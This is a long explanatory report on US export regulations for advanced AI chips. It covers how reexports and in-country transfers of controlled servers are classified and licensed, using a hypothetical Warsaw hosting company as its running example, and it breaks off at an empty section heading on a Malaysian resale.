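# Reexport and In-Country Transfer Rules for Controlled AI Chips under US Export Regulations

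## The regulations, the chips and the country lists

US export law still applies to an advanced AI chip after it leaves the United States. Suppose a hosting company in Warsaw lawfully bought a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips from an American supplier, has run it for two years and now wants to sell it. It has offers from another company in Warsaw and from a dealer in Malaysia that buys used hardware for customers it declines to name. Either sale may need a US license, even though the American supplier is not involved and the server will not pass through the United States. The hosting company is responsible for finding out whether it needs one.

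### The agency and its reach

The license would come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1753 of the act allows BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, as BIS explained in *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another, as the sale to Malaysia would. An in-country transfer changes an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, as the sale inside Warsaw would.

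Section 1762 of the same act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, which is one reason the law on AI chips changes so abruptly. The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the "November 2026 rule"), took effect the day it was published, 19 November 2026, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS drafted it with the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

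The duties attach to the item and to whoever moves it, regardless of nationality. BIS told companies outside the United States in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) that a US-origin item subject to the EAR stays subject to them however many times its owners resell it. A foreign company that ignores this risks civil penalties and losing its eligibility to receive US exports.

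Under the same guidance, foreign-made goods also fall under the EAR if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content, or if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software and are bound for specified destinations. The direct-product test matters a great deal for AI chips because most advanced ones are made in Taiwan. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the direct-product rule for advanced computing items.

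BIS imposed the first controls on these chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. In the preamble to the revision, BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. One commenter had objected that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 text, so smaller firms would either break the rules unknowingly or turn away lawful trade out of caution. The hosting company in Warsaw is that kind of firm. BIS denied that the rules were so hard to understand, but it did simplify the chip thresholds.

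Copies of the regulations from before 19 November 2026 may show a worldwide license requirement that no longer exists. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. Under Executive Order 14434, new official texts also use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so a search for the old terms will miss them.

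### How a chip comes under control

The Commerce Control List contains the goods that BIS controls by description. According to BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions part of the EAR, the list has ten categories, each with five groups. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. ECCN 4A090 is in category 4, computers.

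ECCN 3A090 names no manufacturer and no model. It covers graphics processors, tensor processors, custom accelerators and other processing chips, and selects among them by two measures of performance. The full entry appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with these thresholds:

| Entry | Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density |
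|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The November 2026 rule changed where these chips need a license, but Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes no revision of the thresholds.

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, weighted by the precision of the numbers it handles:

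TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up nearly all the work of training or running a neural network. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A datasheet figure in operations per second therefore normally includes the 2 already, and doubling it again gives twice the correct TPP.

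Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. If it can process both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rate counts. A sparse matrix has many zeros, which the chip can skip, so datasheets list much higher rates for sparse matrices. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum of their TPPs.

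Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which 3A090.a covers a chip of any size.

The classification of weaker chips also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, the three-dimensional kind that modern manufacturing processes use. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimeters of such dies has a density of about 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. With 400 square millimeters, its density is 5.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. With 800 square millimeters, its density is 2.5 and it falls under neither paragraph.

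The purpose of the chip can also take it out of the entry. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers is outside 3A090.a and .b if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above the chip stays inside, even if it is a graphics card for video games. (A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.)

Most buyers abroad purchase servers rather than bare chips, and a server has its own classification. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain chips meeting the 3A090.a or .b thresholds. Some servers are classified elsewhere because of another feature, such as encryption, which would place them in category 5, telecommunications and information security. In 2023 BIS therefore added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs, including 5A002 and 5A992, to cover products and software that would otherwise have kept an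 ordinary classification despite the chips involved. One qualifying chip is enough to place a product under 4A090 or a .z paragraph, so a server with one H100 has the same classification as an otherwise identical server with eight. A chip that the data-center exclusion removes from 3A090 does not place a server under either provision.

Under BIS's *Part 732*, the EAR's step-by-step guide to the regulations, the exporter, reexporter or transferor is responsible for classifying the item correctly, and a wrong classification does not remove the need for a license. A seller in doubt can ask BIS, which must answer. A company reselling a US-origin server unchanged can use the server's existing classification, so a good first step for the hosting company in Warsaw is to ask its American supplier for the ECCN.

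### The country groups

For many goods, a seller takes the reason for control from the ECCN and looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart. The main license requirement in the entry for AI chips, which is based on "regional stability", refers to groups of countries instead. BIS lists those groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*.

Group A consists largely of members of the international export control arrangements. Column A:1, for example, follows the membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and on civilian goods with military uses. *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes Group A as the group with the least stringent controls. Group D lists countries by the kind of concern they raise: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile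 technology (D:4) and a US arms embargo (D:5). Israel, Taiwan and Kazakhstan appear in both groups, so membership in Group A does not by itself determine which controls apply to a country. The lists also change. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is now in Group A and no longer in Group D.

Column D:5 matters most for AI chips. It includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iraq, Libya, Venezuela, Afghanistan and Nicaragua, among others. For export control purposes China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, which is why the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". A chip may not go to a D:5 destination without a license. The rules also restrict sales to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of these destinations, wherever the firm operates.

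The State Department, not BIS, decides which countries are in D:5, through its list of countries under a US arms embargo. Where that list differs from BIS's table, the State Department's list controls. For example, the State Department took Cambodia off its list on 7 November 2025, but BIS did not remove Cambodia's D:5 mark from its table until 3 February 2026. The mark had no legal effect in the meantime. If the State Department embargoed a new country, the restriction could likewise apply to sellers before BIS updated its table. BIS's online lookup tool, *Interactive Country Groups*, uses the same table, so it can also be out of date.

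Even an up-to-date table is no longer enough to determine whether a license is required. The November 2026 rule added a license requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. None of the five is in Group D, and Brazil and Singapore are in Group A.

### The buyer, and what the seller knows

In § 748.5 of the EAR, BIS defines the parties to a sale by what they do. The purchaser is the person abroad who enters into the transaction to buy the item. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession only as an agent, to pass the item along. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the item. The end user is the person abroad who receives and finally uses the item. One company often fills several of these roles. If the second Warsaw company buys the server for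 its own machine room, it is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user.

A dealer that buys goods to resell is not their end user. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), guidance for American exporters, describes a foreign buyer that resells goods and, for competitive reasons, refuses to name its customers even when the seller asks. The Census Bureau considers asking for the end user's name and address a sign of due diligence, but the buyer may still not answer. The dealer may only be worried that a supplier who learns its customers' names will sell to them directly. But the chip rules depend on who the end user is and who owns it, and a seller cannot check either without a name.

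How much that ignorance helps or hurts the seller depends on the definition of "knowledge", which decides whether several of the license requirements apply. The definition in § 772.1, as BIS (2004) quoted it in a proposal to amend it, covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists and awareness of "a high probability" that it exists or will come about. A person's "conscious disregard" of known facts is evidence of such awareness. A seller can therefore have knowledge without being certain that a server will end up with a Chinese company, and ignoring signs that this is likely does not protect it. But a seller does not "know" of a diversion that nothing in the facts made probable. Cases between these two require a good deal of judgment about what a dealer's silence means.

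### The questions for a later sale

BIS's step-by-step part reduces a party's obligations to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The fifth concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons proliferation project, and will seldom arise with a used server. For a sale abroad it helps to ask something else near the start, namely whether the event is one that the EAR regulate at all. The hosting company in Warsaw would then work through the following:

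- **Is the item covered?** Yes. An H100 is far above the 3A090.a threshold, so the server falls under 4A090 or a .z paragraph.
- **Is this a regulated event?** Yes, for both offers. The sale to Malaysia is a reexport, and the sale in Warsaw gives the server a new end user in the same country.
- **Where is it going?** Poland is not in Group D. Malaysia has needed a license since 19 November 2026, with an exclusion for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.
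- **Who will receive it?** The Warsaw buyer needs a check of its ownership, because a parent company in China would bring in a license requirement that the address in Poland does not reveal. The dealer's customers cannot be checked while they have no names, so the company cannot tell whether the American exclusion covers them either.
- **What will they use it for?** A buyer that runs the server for its own website raises little difficulty. A data center that rents out computing power on a large scale to companies based in China or Macau may need a license under the November 2026 rule, even if the server never leaves Warsaw.

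## Which later events abroad the rules cover

The hosting company in Warsaw needs to consider a license only if its server is "subject to the EAR" and the planned sale is a reexport or an in-country transfer. The tests for both are in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations. Meeting both tests does not by itself mean the company needs a license, as BIS (2022) made explicit for foreign-made goods.

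### Why the chip is still under US law

Everything of US origin is subject to the EAR, wherever it is. So is everything physically in the United States, including goods that only pass through on their way from one foreign country to another. Part 734 doesn't define US origin, but BIS guidance for companies abroad describes it as production in the United States. By that standard, an AI chip designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan is foreign-made. It is less clear whether a chip with a wafer from Arizona and packaging from Taiwan is of US origin, because neither text specifies how much work abroad ends that status. The answer seldom matters for a controlled AI chip, because a foreign-made one will usually be subject to the EAR anyway under the foreign direct product rule.

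BIS has several direct-product rules, each for different goods or destinations. The one for AI chips, § 734.9(h), applies only to products under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, certain related technology, and the chips, computers and components in seven of the .z paragraphs. These products include the H100 and servers that contain it.

A listed product must also come from US technology, in one of two ways. It may be the direct product, meaning the immediate result, of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under any of 27 ECCNs for electronics, computers and telecommunications. Or it may come from a foreign factory that is the direct product of US-origin technology or software under those ECCNs. The factory also qualifies if just one "major component" is such a direct product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A Taiwanese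 factory with mostly Dutch and Japanese machines could therefore meet the condition because one essential tester was built from listed US technology.

The remaining condition is knowledge that the item is going to "any location worldwide", so no destination is excluded. The rule used to be narrower, and as of August 2026 the model certificate that BIS prints at the end of Part 734 for suppliers to sign still described the older scope. That scope covered chips bound for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except countries also in A:5 or A:6), or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. Morrison Foerster considered it a major development that the worldwide scope remained in place after the November 2026 rule.

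A return to the older scope would have left a large gap in the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, because none of them is in Group D. For example, BIS could not have required a license for a Taiwan-made chip going from Poland to a Malaysian-owned company unless another provision made the chip subject to the EAR.

Foreign-made goods with American parts inside can also come under the EAR through the de minimis test in § 734.4, which depends on how much of the product's value is American:

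US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

Under this test, a shipment to most destinations is outside the EAR if the share is 25 percent or less. The limit is 10 percent for countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and Cuba.

An American part counts toward the share of controlled content only if it would need a license to be shipped by itself, in the form in which the manufacturer received it, to the country where the finished product is going. It must also be essential to the product, customarily sold with it and shipped with it. American technology used to design or produce the product does not count. The controlled content and the finished product are both valued at fair market prices, which the owner may not reduce for depreciation.

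Suppose a factory in Mexico builds a server that sells for $300,000 and contains eight US-made accelerators worth $25,000 each. If the server is going to a Malaysian company, the accelerators count as controlled content because each would need a license to go there alone. They make up $200,000 of the $300,000, or 67 percent, so the server is subject to the EAR. An ordinary shipment of the accelerators to Poland would need no license, so their controlled value for that destination is zero. Because the result depends on the shipment, a server that this test left outside the EAR when it went to Poland can become subject to them when it is sent on to Malaysia.

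The instructions for the de minimis calculation refer to the country of destination. They exclude the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR from the count, but they do not address requirements such as the headquarters rule, which can apply to a buyer in Poland because its parent is in China. Some goods also get no de minimis allowance, or get one only on conditions. Section 734.4 lists certain high-performance computers with US-origin semiconductors among its exceptions, and products with American encryption components must meet extra requirements before the percentages apply. The November 2026 rule removed the allowance for chips in data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to restricted customers.

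### From a factory in Taiwan to a rack in Warsaw

Now suppose the accelerators come from Taiwan and only the assembly takes place in Mexico. The chips are subject to the EAR on the way to Mexico because they are on the list in § 734.9(h), American software or equipment almost certainly went into making them, and the rule covers destinations worldwide. The rule also expressly covers a chip that will go into a controlled computer, wherever that computer is going.

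The finished server needs a separate analysis. It is on the product list under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. It too is a direct product if listed US technology went directly into making it, or if the Mexican factory uses an essential machine or tester derived from such technology.

The rules are less clear when the chips inside are the server's only connection to US technology. For chipmaking equipment, BIS addressed that situation explicitly in § 734.9(k), which covers a machine that merely contains a chip from a qualifying plant. Section 734.9(h) has no such clause for servers. An owner would be unwise to rely on the difference, because the chips were subject to the EAR when they went into the server and nothing in § 734.9(h) releases them once they are installed.

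Such a server can be subject to the EAR as a direct product even if its US-origin content is far below 25 percent. Section 734.3 lists the direct-product and de minimis routes separately, and either is enough. The de minimis calculation counts only US-origin content, so it leaves out chips fabricated in Taiwan, which are foreign-made even though they are subject to the EAR. The American share of the server might therefore be only a few percent, which can lead its owner to conclude wrongly that the server is not subject to the EAR.

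An owner who cannot work out how a server was made can ask the supplier for the model certificate, in which an authorized employee attests that the goods are subject to the EAR under one or more named direct-product rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not regard it as the only step in a company's due diligence. A supplier that copied the August 2026 wording would be attesting to the older, narrower scope.

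A company can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion, but under § 734.3(d) it may not rely on either as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. A sensible working assumption is that an H100 server is subject to the EAR. Researching the server's origins is useful mainly to someone who hopes to show that it isn't.

### Reexports

Under § 734.14, a reexport of goods is an "actual shipment or transmission" from one foreign country to another "in any manner". It does not require a sale, a payment or a new owner, so an engineer who carries an accelerator between two such countries in hand luggage reexports it.

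A shipment can be a reexport even if the item has never been in the United States. If a Taiwanese factory ships chips to Mexico, and the finished server containing them is then shipped to Warsaw, both shipments are reexports.

Under § 734.14(c), countries that an item only passes through do not count as destinations. If a truck carries the server from Warsaw through Germany to Lisbon, the reexport is to Portugal. The rule also prevents a seller from treating a stopover as the destination, because a shipment that will pass through Germany on its way to Malaysia is a reexport to Malaysia from the start. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) dropped the word "transshipped" from this provision on the ground that "transit" already covered it.

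In the same document, BIS confirmed that sending an item to the United States is not a reexport and that the EAR do not regulate imports into the country. The hosting company can therefore return its server to the American supplier without a reexport license. If the supplier repairs the server and sends it back, that shipment is a new export from the United States.

A change of ownership is a reexport only for spacecraft. BIS wrote a separate paragraph for them, which treats a transfer of registration, control or ownership of certain satellites as a reexport even if nothing moves. The rules have no such paragraph for chips or servers, so selling a server to a foreign buyer who leaves it in place is not a reexport, though it may be an in-country transfer.

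Under the definition, showing technology or source code to a person of another nationality can also count as a reexport to that person's country. This rule applies to chip designs and manufacturing data. A foreign technician's work on an ordinary server triggers the rule only if it reveals controlled technology or source code.

### In-country transfers

BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within one country. This wording is BIS's second version, and the first is still in circulation.

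Before 2008 the EAR often used "transfer", and in some places "retransfer", to mean a transfer within one foreign country. BIS (2008) replaced these uses with a single term for an in-country transfer, which it defined as the shipment, transmission or release of an item "from one person to another person" within a single foreign country. It also made a ban on supplying certain nuclear activities cover in-country transfers, as the bans for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons already did.

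The proposal drew one public comment. The commenter opposed regulating these transfers at all, or at least wanted to limit the provisions to US persons, objecting that they were extraterritorial. BIS agreed that they were, and replied that the EAR control items anywhere in the world and that their jurisdiction "follows the 'item'". Without the provisions, a foreign national could knowingly pass US goods to a missile or chemical weapons project in the same country without breaking the EAR. BIS added that no foreign government had commented on the proposal.

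The commenter also called the provisions unenforceable. BIS responded by describing its export control officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Moscow, who arrange checks on how buyers use US goods and work with host governments and local businesses. This answers only part of the objection, because officers can visit buyers they know about, but a sale between two companies in Warsaw need not create a customs record that would lead an officer to the new owner.

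In 2016 BIS gave export, reexport and in-country transfer their own sections, effective 1 September. It made the revision to bring the EAR's terms closer to those in the State Department's arms export regulations. BIS also removed the reference to a second person from the definition of in-country transfer and added the present test of end use and end user.

The new wording is broader in one respect, because it now covers a company that keeps a server but puts it to a different end use. It is also narrower, because it excludes handovers that change neither the end user nor the end use, such as when a company leaves a server with a warehouse for a month and then takes it back.

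BIS's guidance for companies abroad, dated October 2015, still defines an in-country transfer as a transfer from one person to another. A company that relies on it could worry about moving chips to a warehouse and overlook a change in how they are used. The regulation takes precedence over the guidance. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule does not include any to the definitions of reexport or in-country transfer.

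### What is excluded

Section 734.18 lists activities that are not exports, reexports or transfers. Only two of them cover hardware. One is launching an item into space, and the other is moving items among the US states, Puerto Rico and other US territories, so shipping a server from Guam to Hawaii is not an export. The rest concern technology and software, such as data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient and that nobody intentionally stores in a Country Group D:5 country.

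The only exclusion in § 734.16 itself covers transfers of technology or software within one foreign country among people who are not "foreign persons". A server is hardware, so an American company's branch in Warsaw cannot use this exclusion to sell one to another American company there.

There is no exclusion for shipments between affiliated companies, temporary moves, court-ordered sales or old equipment. A license exception may permit some of these, but they remain regulated and must meet the exception's conditions.

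### Ordinary events, sorted

The duty to check falls on whoever later reexports or transfers the item. BIS wrote in 2016 that an export "is not the cause of a third person's later reexport of the same item". The American supplier does not reexport the Warsaw server merely because it sold it, although the supplier could be liable if, for example, it conspired with the later seller.

Many common events have a clear classification:

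| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to another Warsaw company that will run the server | In-country transfer | The end user changes within Poland |
| Sale to a company in Berlin, which collects the server | Reexport | The server goes from one foreign country to another |
| Shipment to the seller's own subsidiary in Prague | Reexport | The definition has no exception for affiliates |
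| Moving racks to the company's own site in Kraków for the same work | Neither | Country, end user and end use stay the same |
| Moving the same racks to the company's own site in Prague | Reexport | A border crossing is enough, even with the same owner and user |
| Sale to a bank that leases the server straight back | Neither | The owner changes, but the end user and end use do not |
| Sending a faulty accelerator to a repair depot in the Netherlands and getting it back | Two reexports | Each crossing counts separately |

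Under § 734.12, a company that complies with the EAR is still responsible for following applicable foreign laws, so a shipment out of Poland may also need a check under Polish and European Union export law.

**Sale to a dealer.** The Malaysian dealer's offer is easy to classify because the server would cross a border. An offer from a dealer in Warsaw would be harder to classify. One could argue that no transfer takes place until the dealer finds a customer, since the dealer is not the end user, or that the end user changed when the hosting company gave up the server for good. The 2008 definition would have covered the sale to the dealer because it covered a change of the person holding the server. The current definition does not settle whether that sale is a transfer. It is safer to treat it as one and ask for the customer's name before handing over the server.

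**Affiliates in the same country.** If the hosting company gives the server to a sister company in Warsaw, the end user has changed on a plain reading, because a different legal entity will be using the server. But § 734.16 does not address corporate groups, and a group that runs all its machines through one department could argue that the real user is the same. This argument is weakest when the two companies have different owners higher in the ownership chain, because ownership can determine whether a license is required.

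**A different use by the same owner.** Part 734 has no test for how different a new use must be to count as a change in end use. A company that switches a server from hosting online shops to training AI models has arguably changed its end use, but it could also describe both as commercial computing in a data center. The answer is clearer where the EAR name a use and attach a consequence to it, as the November 2026 rule does for data centers that begin supplying significant computing power to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a D:5 country. BIS requires the data center's owner or operator "or other party making the transfer" to get a license, even though no chip has moved.

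**Leases.** If a customer leases the server and runs it in its own machine room in Warsaw, the customer becomes the end user and delivery is an in-country transfer. When the lease ends and the owner resumes using the server, the end user changes again. If the customer's machine room is in Prague instead, delivery and return are both reexports.

A customer may instead rent the whole server for three years while it stays in the hosting company's racks. The customer decides what the machine does but never receives it, and the EAR's definition of an end user requires receipt. In 2016 BIS stated that the EAR, with narrow exceptions, do not control services as such. That statement supports treating remote rental as a service and not a transfer, except for the uses that BIS has since singled out. This reading is less convincing where the contract gives one customer exclusive control of identified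 machines, an arrangement that the definition of in-country transfer does not address.

Whether the sale of a company that owns a server counts as a transfer depends on the form of the deal. If a buyer purchases the hosting company's assets, the buyer's own company will run the servers, so the end user has changed. If the buyer purchases the hosting company's shares, the same legal entity still runs the same servers for the same work. That is not a transfer under the wording of § 734.16, and the special paragraph on spacecraft suggests that BIS addresses changes of ownership or control explicitly when it intends to regulate them.

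Yet the share sale may matter more for the chip controls. If the buyer is Chinese, the server now belongs to a company with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, and a new shipment to that company would fall under the headquarters rule. Neither § 734.16 nor BIS's guidance for companies abroad addresses whether an end user with a new parent is a new end user. Under the literal reading, a restricted buyer that could not order servers could still acquire them by buying shares in a company that owns them. A seller facing such a buyer should get an answer from BIS before closing. A merger in which the hosting company ceases to exist raises a similar question, because another legal entity takes its place without any sale of the equipment.

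**Seizure by a lender.** Many companies borrow against their servers. Granting a lender a security interest changes neither who uses the servers nor where they are. The same is true if the borrower defaults and legal title passes to the lender while the servers keep running for the borrower. If the lender moves the servers to a warehouse in Warsaw, whether the rules cover the move is as uncertain as it is with a dealer, because the old user has lost them and there is no new user yet. A sale from the warehouse to a company that will run them in Poland is an in-country transfer, and a sale to a company abroad is a reexport when the servers leave. In both cases the lender is the seller and has to make the checks. The definitions do not depend on whether the borrower consented, so an insolvency administrator or a court-appointed seller is in the same position. Lenders therefore have a reason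 to find out, before making the loan, where and to whom they could lawfully resell the collateral.

**Used equipment.** The definitions of reexport and in-country transfer do not distinguish new goods from used ones. A US-origin server remains subject to the EAR after its warranty has expired and its book value has reached zero. Wear does not change its classification, because TPP depends on a chip's theoretical peak performance. An H100 removed from the server is still a controlled chip under 3A090, and if it is of US origin, the de minimis test does not apply because that test covers only foreign-made goods. Chips that no longer work are a harder case, which an owner can avoid by destroying them before shipment. Part 734 has no special rule for scrap, so on its plain wording, sending them to a recycler in another country is still a shipment of the items across a border.

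**Renewing a software key.** Renewing a server's expiring license key can also be a new event, even if the server has not moved or changed users. Under § 734.19, a key that grants or renews the right to use hardware has the same classification as the hardware and needs the same authorization. If the original shipment needed no license but BIS later imposes a requirement, that requirement applies to later keys. BIS gives the example of a user it has since added to the Entity List, its list of companies subject to special license requirements. Similarly, if a Malaysian-owned data center bought its servers before 19 November 2026, continuing to run them is not a reexport, but sending the data center a renewal key from Singapore is. The provision does not cover keys that only unlock a dormant feature, although the added feature may change the server's classification.

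## Destinations that need a license

Once a planned sale counts as a reexport or an in-country transfer, the seller has to check the destination. The test for AI chips is in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR. A controlled AI chip, or a server containing one, now needs a license for these destinations:

| Destination | License needed since | Exclusion for US-headquartered recipients |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | October 2022 | No |
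| Macau | January 2023 | No |
| Other countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless also in A:5 or A:6 | November 2023 | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 19 November 2026 | Yes, if the seller reports |

Poland is not in the table, so a sale there needs no license based on destination, but it may still need one because of the buyer or the planned use.

The requirement covers transactions "to or within" a listed country, so it applies to exports and reexports ("to") as well as in-country transfers ("within"). The hosting company in Warsaw therefore needs a license to ship its server to Jakarta, and a company in Jakarta needs one to sell a server to the firm next door. The sale within Jakarta is easier to overlook because it doesn't require crossing a border or filing a customs declaration, and it may not involve an American.

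This test depends on where the chip will be, not on who owns the company that receives it. A Singaporean company can equip a data center in Warsaw without a destination-based license, but a German company needs one to equip a data center in Singapore. The headquarters rule, by contrast, applies to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country wherever they operate.

Related software and technology are covered too. BIS has at times set different destinations for 3A090.a chips and the weaker 3A090.b chips, so a seller of a .b chip should look for its ECCN in the current § 742.6 and not rely on summaries that refer only to "advanced semiconductors". As of June 2026, the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of § 742.6, had a separate paragraph for high-bandwidth memory sold by itself, which required a license only for Macau and D:5 countries. The same text exempted "deemed" exports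 and reexports, meaning the disclosure of technology to foreign nationals.

### China and Macau

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and required a license to send either to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023 because of the risk that chips shipped there would end up in mainland China. This was the first time BIS extended the chip controls to a place mainly because of where the goods might go next, and it added the five countries in 2026 for the same reason.

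BIS can approve applications for destinations that need a license. It used to presume that it would deny applications for China and Macau, but since January 2026 it has considered some chips case by case, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

### The wider country groups

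At first, the license requirement covered only China and Macau, so buying through a third country was an obvious way around it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October and in force from 17 November, extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5. This added dozens of countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

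BIS did not apply the destination-based license requirement to countries that are also in column A:5 or A:6. These columns list the countries eligible for a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, with broader eligibility for A:5 than for A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 because of missile technology but also in A:6, so a chip can go there without a destination-based license. Kazakhstan is in D:1 and also in Group A, but not in A:5 or A:6, so a chip going there needs a license.

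This requirement applies to country groups, so the countries it covers change whenever BIS edits the country table. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates needed a license under the 2023 rule, but the country has since left Group D and this requirement no longer covers it. Sellers therefore have to check the current table, even for countries they know were restricted two years ago.

The text of this requirement had a gap between May 2025 and November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the D-group list with a worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips, but BIS did not enforce that requirement, and by June 2026 the paragraph on Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 applied only to weaker chips. Read literally, § 742.6 then contained no enforced destination requirement for an H100 going to Kazakhstan, or even to China. BIS clearly did not read it that way, since it kept setting conditions for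 licenses to China. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring the earlier requirement for the three groups, which brings the text back in line with BIS's practice.

### The five countries added in November 2026

The November 2026 rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil individually, outside the group table. The carve-out for A:5 and A:6 does not cover Singapore, even though it is in A:6. BIS thus treats Singapore as eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization but also as a place from which AI chips are unusually likely to be diverted.

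The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS's summary of the rule lists the risk of diversion as the only criterion for adding a country and gives no criteria for removing one.

BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with consequences including import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign persons involved in the evasion could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List. An owner in a country that is not yet listed but has a large trade in used servers therefore has reason to check the country list when signing the contract and again just before delivery.

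### The exclusion for American companies

In the five countries only, the destination-based license requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the qualifying company must be the ultimate consignee or the end user. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can therefore receive an H100 server without a destination-based license, but a Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese or German company cannot. An American company's subsidiary in Kazakhstan cannot either, because Kazakhstan is not one of the five.

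The seller's nationality makes no difference. An American-owned data center in Johor needs a license to sell its old servers to a Malaysian company, but a Malaysian company doesn't need one to sell servers to the data center. An American-owned operator can therefore buy servers in the five countries without a license, but needs one to resell them there unless the buyer is also American-owned. Its Malaysian competitor needs a license for the same purchase, which puts local cloud companies at a disadvantage against American ones in their own market.

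The exclusion depends on reporting by the exporter, reexporter or transferor. In a sale inside Malaysia, the transferor is the seller, so a Malaysian company selling to an American-owned buyer must report to the US government even though it needs no license. It cannot put off the report, because the sale does not qualify for the exclusion without it.

When the buyer is a dealer, the consignee and the end user may be different companies. Suppose the hosting company in Warsaw sells the server to an American-owned dealer in Kuala Lumpur, which intends to resell to Malaysian customers. On a literal reading, the shipment to the dealer needs no license because the ultimate consignee is American. The dealer would then need a license for its own sale, which would be an in-country transfer to a Malaysian end user. If BIS instead applied the rule based on the dealer's customers, the hosting company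 would need the license. Under either reading, one of the two companies must get a license before a Malaysian-owned customer receives the server.

The exclusion removes only the destination requirement, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies may still need a license under the separate control on data centers.

### One resale in Malaysia

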